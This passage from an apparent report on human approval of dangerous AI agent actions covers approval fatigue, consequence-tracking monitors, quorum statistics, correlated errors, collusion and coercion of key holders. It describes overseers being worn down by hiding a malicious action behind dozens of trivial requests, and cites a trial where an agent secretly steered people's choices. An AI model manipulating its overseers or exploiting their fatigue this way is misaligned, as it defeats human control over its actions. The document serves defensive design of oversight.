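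To detect such cumulative violations, software has to track where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file was made from. The new file inherits the history of all of them, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive into it. Before an action runs, the monitor uses that history to work out what the action would do, then compares the result with the user's original instructions. It correctly flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 16 when it had no record of earlier steps.

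People found cumulative violations harder too. With the consequence stated on the screen, the volunteers approved 22 of 80 (27.5%), compared with 7 of 40 (17.5%) of the violations visible in the request itself. Where the violation ran through several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as with the plain log. A one-sentence summary may be too short to convey a chain of steps.

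### From routine prompts to formal decisions

A board deciding whether to erase an archive rarely faces such a decision, can take a day over it, and will have to answer for the result, unlike a tester on his fiftieth prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, though a third said they had become less careful over time and a fifth approved by default. If they do look more closely at such requests, habits from routine prompts may not carry over to grave ones.

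These self-reports may be unreliable. Nearly half of the same respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command. People may also overrate how much they understand. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed at length described only partial understanding or none.

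Some evidence suggests that attention also declines in slower, more formal decisions. When an AI agent proposes a change to a software project, a human reviewer can read the code, comment on it and ask for corrections before approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 such reviews by 400 people. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%.

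The agents may have written better code, which would also explain why reviewers commented less. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. But they found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, and improvements to the agents would have followed the calendar date. So habit probably played a part, though how large a part is unknown.

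Rarity can also make a board less alert. A member who has signed forty sound requests in five years has good reason to expect the forty-first to be sound. And if an AI system prepares the request, it may also write the explanation that the board relies on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. It is hard to tell how much the agent influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway, but the result suggests that people with plenty of time can still follow a recommendation too readily.

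The 13.6% figure probably understates what a careful board would catch. But none of these studies found a ratio close to 20, and a board would have to measure its own ratio before claiming one that high.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to request fewer approvals. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no errors in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so it shows how extra oversight could backfire without proving that it does.

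An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the system sent most routine actions for review, and no chance when it sent about a quarter of them. Someone who can file requests with a board could send dozens of trivial ones just before the important one. The gate should therefore limit how many requests reach the members each day, and trivial requests shouldn't need a quorum.

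*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a rule for deciding which requests people should see. Software may act alone within limits that an accountable person has set, provided its actions are easy to undo and someone checks a sample afterwards. People should approve individual actions when the harm would be serious or hard to reverse and there is time for a proper review. If there isn't time, nobody should count the approval as a check. Erasing the only copy of an archive is clearly an action that people should approve.

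Grouping more actions into each decision creates a different problem. If a company bundles 400 actions into one request, members can easily overlook a harmful one, even if they sign the exact actions rather than a general plan.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, propose a way for one decision to cover a lot of work without leaving the result open. They studied 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files, and in 105 of them the user's review was part of the cause. Some users had approved everything automatically, while others had seen prompts that were accurate but uninformative. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run whatever the script contains.

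The YoloFS file system lets the agent work but holds back its changes from the real files. At the end, the user sees the net effect as a list of files added, modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed on the list, and the user would have to notice it to reject it.

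A board could sign a list like this, and the record would contain the exact result the members approved. Holding changes back has limits, however, because nobody can reverse an agent's reading a password or sending an email. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed their system to require permission before it opens sensitive files.

### Showing the consequence

Every request should tell the members what it will change. For the erasure, the screen might read, "After this, the company will have no copy of its customer records from before 2019, and nobody will be able to restore them." Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer the original restriction in the user's own words, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and links to the evidence. Their interface deliberately shows no verdict, so the reviewer must decide whether the effect is acceptable.

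Telling signers the consequence of an action seems worth doing, even though the benefit over a full log is uncertain. Volunteers answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the stated consequence. But a confident but wrong statement could mislead the whole board. In testing, the monitor that would supply these statements failed to flag 13 of 120 violations. It missed seven outright and returned no verdict on the other six. Hossain and colleagues want a further study in which some summaries are deliberately false, to see whether reviewers notice.

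If the signed request includes the statement of consequences, the record shows what each member could have understood, but not whether she read the statement. An investigator can then rule out the excuse that the request was too technical.

### Reasons written before signing

A board could ask each member to write a few sentences before her device will sign, explaining what the action does, which of its effects can't be undone and why she thinks it is right. To answer, she has to work out at least some of the consequences. The questions should be specific, because a member could answer a general one with "I have reviewed this request and approve," which would fit any request.

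If an AI system has recommended the action, Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to answer first. None of the 2026 approval experiments asked people to write reasons, so how much a board would benefit is a guess.

Even if the reasons changed no decisions, they would be the only evidence in the record that an investigator could use to tell a misinformed signer from a careless one. If a member wrote that copy A was intact when it wasn't, the investigator would know that she had thought about the right question but had false information. If she wrote nothing about copy A, she probably hadn't considered it.

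Everyone who contributes to a threshold signature has to sign the same message, so each member should sign her own reasons separately with an ordinary personal key, and the gate should require those signatures too. The reasons a member signs may still not be her own, because an AI assistant can write plausible ones in seconds. Members who meet in one room could write theirs by hand, but a board that works remotely has no good way to know who or what wrote them.

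The device can also record how long each member had the request open. Ghanem suggests comparing review times with the time available for the decision. A short time is more informative than a long one. A member who approves a twelve-page request after four seconds hasn't read it, but one who has it open for an hour may have been doing something else. Yu and colleagues studied code reviews in which the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer, and they attributed this mainly to longer queues.

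### Test requests with known flaws

The only direct way to learn a signer's catch rate is to send her harmful requests and count how many she refuses. Anthropic's experiment did this once for each of its 1,053 testers. Other industries do it routinely. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of US airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies mix deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and report the share of flawed ones that their decision-makers overrule.

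Counting approvals is a poor way to judge whether a signer gave each request thought. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at any reviewer who approves many requests in a row. But if one request in a hundred is harmful, a signer who makes no mistakes still has a 60% chance of approving fifty in a row. A signer has clearly failed only if they approve requests with known flaws.

A board has to run such tests carefully, because if three members approve a test request to erase the archive, the company has a valid authorization to erase it. The display has to match the signed bytes, so the testers can't change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. Instead, they can mark the test's request number as used before sending it out, since the gate accepts each number only once. They should also give an outsider a sealed list of the tests in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off a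 real request as a test after the board refuses it.

Test results would give the record an estimate of each member's likelihood ratio, which no signature contains. The estimate will be rough, because a board makes few decisions. If a member catches all of her first ten test requests, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and her ratio could be below 4. Showing that she catches at least 95% would take 59 tests without a miss, or almost ten years at one test every two months.

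Batches of practice cases would be much faster. But people who suspect a test tend to read more carefully, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, so a member's practice score will probably be better than her usual performance.

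## Whether the signers judged independently of one another

A board member's test results measure only her own judgment. The company requires three signatures so that members can catch each other's mistakes, which they can do only if they don't all make the same ones. How much the second and third signatures add to the first therefore depends on claim 7, that each member judged the request independently of the others.

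### What a quorum adds at best

Suppose each of n members wrongly approves a harmful request with probability q, and one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The chance that at least m of them approve the request is

P = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), added up for k = m, m + 1, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. Take a three-of-five board whose members each approve one harmful request in ten. Exactly three of them approve with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, exactly four with probability 0.00045 and all five with probability 0.00001. The total is 0.86%, so the board makes this mistake about a twelfth as often as one member would.

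The same rule makes weak reviewers worse. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and a three-of-five board of such testers would approve about 98%. When most members are likely to be fooled, a majority is even more likely to be fooled than one member. The table shows how often a board of five would approve a harmful request under different rules, if its members judged independently and anyone could ask all five:

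| Each member approves | Any 2 of 5 | Any 3 of 5 | Any 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 24.2% | 35% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 86.4% | 99.8% | 98% | 86% | 48% |

Drift's council used the two-of-five rule. If each member approves 24.2% of harmful requests, that rule is worse than leaving the decision to one member, because an attacker can try five people and needs only two to approve.

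The 24.2% approval rate for harmful requests comes from volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues who saw the consequence stated on screen. They also approved 85.8% of sound requests, so a three-of-five board of them would approve 97.7% of sound requests and 9.5% of harmful ones. The board's approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with 3.6 for one volunteer's approval. If one request in ten is harmful, the board's approval would lower the chance of harm to about 1.1%, while one volunteer's would lower it to about 3%.

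Requiring four of the five members to approve raises the ratio to about 62, and the board still approves 85% of sound requests, almost exactly as many as one volunteer does. Requiring all five raises the ratio above 500 but blocks more than half of the sound requests. All these gains disappear if the members follow one person's reading, because the ratio is then 3.6 whatever the threshold.

The ratio of 10 also averages over cases that the signature doesn't distinguish. If the company asks only three members, all three approve, and they judged independently, their individual ratios multiply to 3.55³, or about 45. If it instead asks all five, and three approve and two refuse, the refusals are evidence of harm, since a volunteer refuses 75.8% of harmful requests but only 14.2% of sound ones. Multiplying 45 by (14.2/75.8)² gives about 1.6, which is less than the 3.55 for a single approval.

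The two signatures would look the same. A company that wants to know how much weight to give an approval therefore has to record refusals separately, and it should keep counting responses after three members have agreed.

### The same mistake made several times

A common cause is one fault that makes several signers err together. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests come with a false briefing so convincing that every member approves, and that each member's unrelated mistakes bring her total error rate to 10%, the same as before. The three-of-five board now approves 5.1% of harmful requests instead of 0.86%. Nearly all of that comes from the false briefings, so even requiring all five signatures would leave the figure at 5%.

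Testing the members one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in both cases, so it can't show whether a board is six times less reliable than the formula predicts.

At Bybit, the common cause was the altered web page. Signers can also make the same mistake because some harmful requests are harder to recognize than others. If a fifth of harmful requests were well disguised and fooled 80% of reviewers, while the rest fooled only 10%, a reviewer would miss 24% on average, close to the volunteers' rate. But a three-of-five board would approve about 20% of harmful requests, twice the figure in the table, because a disguise that fools one member will probably fool most of them. These numbers are invented, but Hossain and colleagues found that their volunteers missed some kinds of violation more often than others.

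Anthropic's experiment provides a rare measurement of this effect. A tester and an AI classifier judged each dangerous command without any contact between them. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some commands seem to be hard for both people and software to recognize as dangerous, so a human check and an automated one may miss more of the same commands than their differences suggest.

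### What more signers cannot fix

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered people voting on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a large enough group.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why Condorcet's result almost never applies to a real jury. The result requires each juror to have a separate source of information about what happened. In a courtroom, the facts of the crime influence the evidence, and the same evidence influences every juror. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it will mislead a jury of a thousand as easily as a jury of twelve.

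They illustrate this dependence with a jury. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. You would expect the eleventh to acquit as well, because the evidence must be misleading. If the votes were independent, as Condorcet assumed, you could learn nothing about the eleventh from the first ten.

In one jury model, jurors interpret the same evidence separately, and each is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal reader would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that conclusion. But the ideal reader is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors cannot raise it further.

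The model can be applied to a board that reads one briefing file. Suppose the file for a sound request always looks sound, the file for a harmful request looks sound 5% of the time, and each member reads the file correctly 90% of the time. However many members approve, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20:

| Members who all approve | Ratio if they share one file | Ratio if their evidence and judgments are separate |
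|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 729 |
| 5 | 19.99 | 59,049 |

The last column assumes that each member has separate evidence and is right 90% of the time. When the members all rely on the shared file, the second and third are well worth having because they correct the first member's misreadings. Members beyond the third add almost nothing, and the company would do better to put the effort into checking the file.

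A ceiling of 20 can also prevent the company from reaching the confidence it requires. If one request in ten is harmful and the company wants to be 99.9% sure before it erases an archive, it needs a ratio of 111. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not be enough to convict in a criminal trial, depending on how strictly the court defines reasonable doubt.

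One advantage a board has over a jury is that its members can look for their own evidence, which courts usually forbid jurors to do. For example, a board member can call the storage team to ask whether a backup still works.

A secret ballot does not by itself make the members independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Secrecy prevents one vote from influencing another, but people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same way of thinking about a problem, or worked in the same hot, noisy room. A board whose members all took the same security course could overlook the risks it left out.

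The encyclopedia also describes a more favorable theorem, which allows for circumstances that mislead most people. Larger groups are still more reliable if members are more often likely to be right than likely to be wrong, in a precise sense, and are independent once all shared influences are taken into account. Adding members can therefore help even when they share some influences, but the group's reliability has a limit below certainty, which it doesn't have in Condorcet's theorem.

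### Two nurses and one dose

The best evidence on whether second approvers judge independently comes from hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a drug before the first gives it. The second nurse is supposed to work out separately what the patient should receive. In a primed check, the first nurse tells or shows the second the answer, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "Five milligrams, right?"

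Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues against making these checks mandatory, drawing partly on her own team's studies. In one of them, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses they watched. The nurses checked 36 of these independently (1.0%), gave 3,296 a primed check (92.5%), and gave the other 231 an incomplete check or none.

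The hospital's policy clearly told nurses not to share details that could influence the second check, explained why and included a flow chart. But a nurse had to find a colleague, who was probably busy, and each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average. A company's rule requiring independent judgment is about as much evidence of independence as this hospital's policy was.

Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a mandatory check and 71 without one, where an error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The study couldn't test whether independent checks work because there were too few of them.

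For doses where the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check, the odds of an error were 29% lower when they chose to have one, even though almost all of those checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check. A check may work better when someone asks for it because she is unsure, although nurses who ask may also be more careful in general. Similarly, a board member may gain more from asking a colleague about something that worries her than from collecting a required signature.

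Westbrook's team later ran a randomized trial of truly independent checks. In 41 simulations, 82 nurses prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent pairs caught 77.7%.

The pairs caught more errors than one nurse would, but well short of the number they would have caught if they had judged independently. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and the misses are unrelated, both will miss 11.4% of errors, so a pair should catch 88.6%. The pairs achieved about half of that gain over a single nurse. After adjustment, they caught 11% more errors than nurses working alone, with a 95% interval from 1% to 21%.

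The average also hides a large difference between groups:

| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught with an independent double check | Predicted if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The last column shows the result expected if both nurses in a pair are equally good and check as carefully as they would alone. The experienced nurses came close to this result. The early-career nurses gained nothing from the second check, although they did better than the experienced nurses when working alone.

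The early-career nurses seem to have relied on their partners. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they checked first in a pair, knowing that a second check would follow. Deference may also play a part. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A new board member signing after the chair may hesitate for the same reason.

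Other research on double-checking is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. The study that found fewer errors, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), used a simulated patient and planted errors. Seven of 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with two of 22 told to single-check. The trial was small, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors.

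Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months. This result is less reassuring for a board than for hospitals, because hospitals have bar-code scanners and other safeguards that a board may lack, and nobody is trying to deceive the nurses.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the second nurse thought independently. Two sets of initials on a hospital chart don't show independent judgment, and neither does a signature made with three key shares.

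### Making less effort in a group

The formula for a quorum assumes that a member is as careful on a board as she would be alone. Psychologists have found that people often put less effort into a shared task, an effect called social loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this by having people monitor an automated system, alone or with a partner, while they did other tasks. People who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person.

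Loafing may not fully explain that last result. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, two people who each find 45% should still find about 70% together, provided their misses are unrelated. The partners may therefore have tried less hard and also missed many of the same failures.

A third group also worked in pairs, but expected individual feedback after the experiment. Each person checked about as carefully as someone working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. Pairs loafed only when their members did not expect anyone to look at their individual work.

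Other experiments had similar results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes studies that recorded how often people checked automated decisions in a chemical plant and found that they checked less when they had a partner. It also describes two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The aviation researchers suspected loafing but hadn't measured effort.

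Loafing could make a board's decisions less safe than one person's, even though the record would suggest more scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 75.8% of harmful requests when each decided alone. If serving on a board reduced that by a quarter, each member would catch 57%. Even if the members' mistakes were unrelated, a three-of-five board would then approve 37% of harmful requests, compared with 24% for a volunteer deciding alone. This calculation combines figures from two very different experiments, so it is only an illustration.

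### When two approvers collude

A quorum is supposed to stop dishonest insiders as well as honest mistakes, on the theory that someone who needs accomplices will struggle to find them. Economists have tested a version of this idea, known as the four-eyes principle, in bribery games.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 people play a bribery game for real money. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do nothing, or accept it and do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and took 24 from other participants or from a charity donation. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds.

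When one official decided alone, 25% of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. When two officials had to agree, 47% did. Halving the bribe each of the two received lowered the rate only to 42%. Both officials had a veto, so adding the second should have reduced corruption if they had decided separately.

The officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute, after which any remaining disagreement blocked the deal. The official who first refused often ended up agreeing. Of the deals on which the officials first disagreed about doing the favour, 72.6% went through when each received the full bribe, and 52.7% when they split it.

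Schikora's explanation is that pairs are better than individuals at working out how to profit from a corrupt relationship. A briber can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing, so the arrangement depends on trust. Pairs tended to reward large bribes and withhold the favour after small ones, which encouraged the briber to pay more. In the messages, 56% of statements were about getting more money out of the briber, while only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone mentioned the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed.

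The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials. Nobody risked prison or dismissal, the instructions never mentioned bribery, and players earned about €14 on average. A board member considering selling her approval has far more to lose. In the experiment, both officials also profited automatically, whereas a dishonest board member would have to approach a colleague who might report her.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt in both countries, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) required two people to make the briber's decisions. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when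 they played repeatedly.

Repetition alone can't explain the disagreement, because Schikora's players also met repeatedly and became more corrupt in pairs. The choice of which side has two people can't explain it either, since Bühren and colleagues found more corruption among groups of bribers too. A company therefore can't assume that a second approver discourages corruption, though the experiments don't show that one generally encourages it.

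Communication is plausibly part of the explanation, since it lets a reluctant official hear a reason to give in and lets both officials agree on a plan. But Schikora's officials saw each other's choices before they could send a message, and some may have changed their minds then. He left it to later research to separate the effect of talking from the rest of the procedure. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, compared groups with and without communication and found no significant effect on the bribe-takers. This is weak evidence, but still a reason not to expect much from a ban on discussion alone.

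Rotating the approvers, as the SL5 standard suggests for AI companies, may help more. In Schikora's game, a purely selfish official who expects no further rounds has no reason to do the favour, since it costs her money and she already has the bribe. If the company draws three members at random for each request and announces them at the last moment, nobody can rely on working with the same accomplices next time. A board of five allows only ten groups of three, so rotation would work better with a larger pool.

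### Separate evidence

If all the members of a board rely on one briefing, their judgment can be no better than that briefing, so the most valuable change is to give them different sources. Before approving a request to erase copy B of an archive, for example, they need to know that copy A is intact. One member could restore a sample of files from copy A, another could ask the storage team for its latest test results, and a third could have an outside contractor inspect the copy. A forged status report would then fool at most the member who relied on it.

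The sources also need separate origins. If the storage team and the contractor both read the same monitoring dashboard, the board has only one source. The same problem arises if every member asks the same AI model to review the request, because each may receive the same mistake in slightly different words.

Dividing the work by topic can let a serious problem through. Suppose one member checks the backup, another the legal duty to keep records and a third the wording of the command. Only the first member will discover that copy A is damaged, and under a three-of-five rule the other four can outvote her. Condorcet's reasoning applies when each person has separate evidence on the same question. If the company divides the questions among members, one serious negative finding should stop the request, however many members approve.

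### Hidden votes

The members should also reach their first judgment before they learn anyone else's. A signing page that shows "two of three approvals received" turns the third member's review into a primed check, even if nobody speaks to her. A small board can solve this by sending votes to a secretary who publishes them together. If nobody trusts a secretary, software can do the same job:

1. All five members receive the request without seeing what the others have done.
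2. Each member's software combines her name, the request, her vote and a long random number, then publishes the hash of the result.
3. When all five hashes are in, each member reveals her vote and random number, and anyone can check them against her hash.
4. Only then do the devices of the members who approved produce their signature shares.

Without the random number, anyone could hash the two possible votes and see which one matched. Including the name prevents a member from copying a colleague's hash and later copying her vote. The company also needs to set a deadline and count a missing vote as missing rather than as consent.

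This procedure can't stop two members from phoning each other first. It also shouldn't prevent all discussion, since one member may know something the others need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that deliberation gives each person more information but makes their judgments more alike. A board can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by voting in secret, discussing the request and then voting again, as long as it keeps both sets of votes.

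Those two sets would help an investigator. Five approvals given before any discussion are much stronger evidence of independent judgment than two approvals that rose to five after the chair spoke. The change may have a good explanation, such as a new test result, but the behavior of Schikora's officials shows why someone should ask for one.

### Individual feedback

Keeping votes hidden permanently could encourage loafing, so the company should record each member's votes and review them separately. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore people's effort. A member who knows she will see her own results on test requests, not just the board's overall score, has a similar reason to look carefully. But the experiment was short, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for years.

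The same tests can measure independence directly if every member judges the same cases alone. Suppose two members each miss 10 of 50 harmful practice requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should share about two misses. If they share eight, the second member's approval adds little protection, even though each may be a fairly good reviewer. The company would be better protected if it replaced one of them with someone who makes different mistakes.

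## Whether the signers were free to refuse

A board member can understand a request, judge that it is wrong and sign it anyway because she fears the consequences of refusing. Separate evidence and secret first votes don't help her if someone has threatened her family or controls her job. A signature is therefore not evidence for or against claim 8, that each member was free to refuse.

### Threats, pressure and persuasion

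A physical threat does not change the member's opinion of the request. She still knows that erasing the archive is wrong, but she signs because she fears being hurt. The threat is usually brief and clearly criminal, and she has strong reason to report it once she is safe.

Pressure from a superior works similarly but is harder to recognize. A chief executive who wants the archive gone may only need to mention that contracts are up for renewal. Nobody has broken a law, the pressure can last for years, and even the member may not be sure whether she gave in.

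Persuasion changes what a signer believes. Most approvals properly come about this way, since someone has to explain why an action is a good idea. Persuasion becomes a problem when the person or system that wants the action also controls which arguments and facts the signer hears. She is still free to refuse in the ordinary sense, but she has been given no reason to.

A signature made under any of these influences is identical to one made freely. In the earlier toy example, holders 1 and 3 used the nonces 4 and 9 to make the signature (4, 4). If holder 3 had been signing at gunpoint, her share, her nonce, the challenge and the resulting signature would have been the same. Real nonces are random whether or not the holder is afraid, so studying thousands of signatures wouldn't help identify the forced ones. Any evidence of duress has to come from something added to the signature or recorded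 alongside it.

### Attacks on people who hold keys

Cryptocurrency owners call a physical attack to get someone's keys a wrench attack, after a comic strip in which using a $5 wrench to get a password is cheaper than breaking the code. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) found 105 of these attacks in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the reports didn't give the outcome of the other six. Burglary, kidnapping and robbery were the most common forms, and six victims were murdered. Experience with security did not appear to protect people.

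The true number is certainly higher. The same researchers interviewed ten people who described 11 attacks, only two of which had been reported to the police. Victims worried that reporting an attack would identify them as owners worth attacking again.

Reported wrench attacks are rising. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 verified incidents in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counts 52 in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. All of the increase came in the first quarter. CertiK sells security services, but its count looks conservative because it includes only 33 attacks in France, where the interior minister reported 77 for the same six months.

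The sums are much less certain. CertiK puts the "recorded exposure" for those six months at $124.1 million, which includes unpaid ransoms and money that the authorities froze. Muncaster (2026), in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, gives Chainalysis's figure of $30 million lost by early August. The figures probably differ mostly because the two firms define losses differently.

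An attacker who wants a dangerous AI action approved could have far more at stake than a burglar and would use the same methods, although a board that guards an archive may never attract a kidnapper. CertiK notes that attackers often threaten a key holder's spouse, parent or child instead of the key holder. A board member's own alarm and bodyguard don't protect her against such threats.

### How much a quorum helps

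A quorum is a good defence against an attacker who has to find and threaten each holder separately. Suppose he has a 20% chance of reaching each of the five members, independently of the others. His chance of reaching at least three is then 5.8%. Each additional victim also makes it more likely that someone will call the police. The 20% is invented, but a quorum does reduce the risk if the members live far apart and the attacker doesn't know who they are.

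Ordekian and colleagues recommend multisignature wallets partly because a victim can truthfully say that she cannot move the money alone. Such a wallet protects the money better than it protects her, because the attacker may not believe her or may make her lure a colleague to the house.

Naccache, Pointcheval and Tymen (2001), in *Monotone Signatures*, doubt that a quorum solves the problem of coercion. An attacker can threaten whoever is in charge, who then instructs enough holders to cooperate. If a kidnapper takes the chief executive's daughter, three board members may receive a calm, normal request from the chief executive without being threatened themselves. This objection is strong where holders do as they are told but weaker where they check requests for themselves, which is another reason to want claims 6 and 7.

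Meeting in one room is good evidence that the signers are different people, but it also makes them easier to coerce. An attacker can threaten three members at once if they are together, but would have to reach each one separately if they signed at home. A signing room therefore needs guards and a door that the members can lock.

In two of the attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, victims started a transfer under threat through an exchange that held payments for 24 hours. The delay gave them time to report the theft once they were free, and the exchange stopped the payment. CertiK also advises withdrawal delays, along with signers in different places and an emergency freeze that doesn't depend on the threatened person.

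### When one superior can dismiss everyone

A chief executive who can dismiss all five members doesn't have to find and threaten each one separately, because one remark at a meeting reaches them all. If there is a 20% chance that he would apply such pressure and that it would work, that chance stays close to 20% whether the rule requires one signature or all five. His pressure is a common cause, as a false briefing is.

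Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s give some idea of how far people will obey an authority who can't punish them. In one version, an experimenter told 40 people to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 continued to the maximum. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 people continued to the end.

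Seeing someone else refuse seems to make refusal much easier. Hiding members' votes from each other removes this benefit, because a reluctant member can't see that two colleagues also object. Following the secret vote with a discussion and a second vote recovers some of it.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president.

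The launch system's rules prevented a rogue officer from starting a war. Officers could check the codes in an order to confirm that it came from the proper authority. Two officers in a launch centre had to act together, and a launch normally needed commands from two centres. But the president alone could decide to launch, and nothing in the codes showed whether the president was sane, sober or properly informed.

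The Air Force removed Hering from training, then moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. It argued before a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order doesn't need to know whether the order is lawful. Hering disagreed, but the board ruled against him.

The Air Force took this position because nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that officers will obey within minutes, and officers who each reconsidered the president's judgment would weaken that belief. A company that wants its board to carry out the chief executive's decisions reliably could copy this design. But the members would then only be confirming who gave the order, so the company couldn't count them as people who authorized the action. An archive can wait a few days, so the company has no comparable reason to give up the members' judgment.

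Hering also lost his career over a question he asked in a classroom, when no order was pending, and his classmates presumably noticed. Board members who have seen a colleague removed for asking questions may be afraid to refuse, but their signatures will look just as valid as before.

### Panic passwords

A duress signal is a hidden sign, in an approval or in the act of giving it, that the signer is being forced. Some home alarms, for example, have a normal code and a panic code. Both turn off the siren, but the panic code also silently calls for help.

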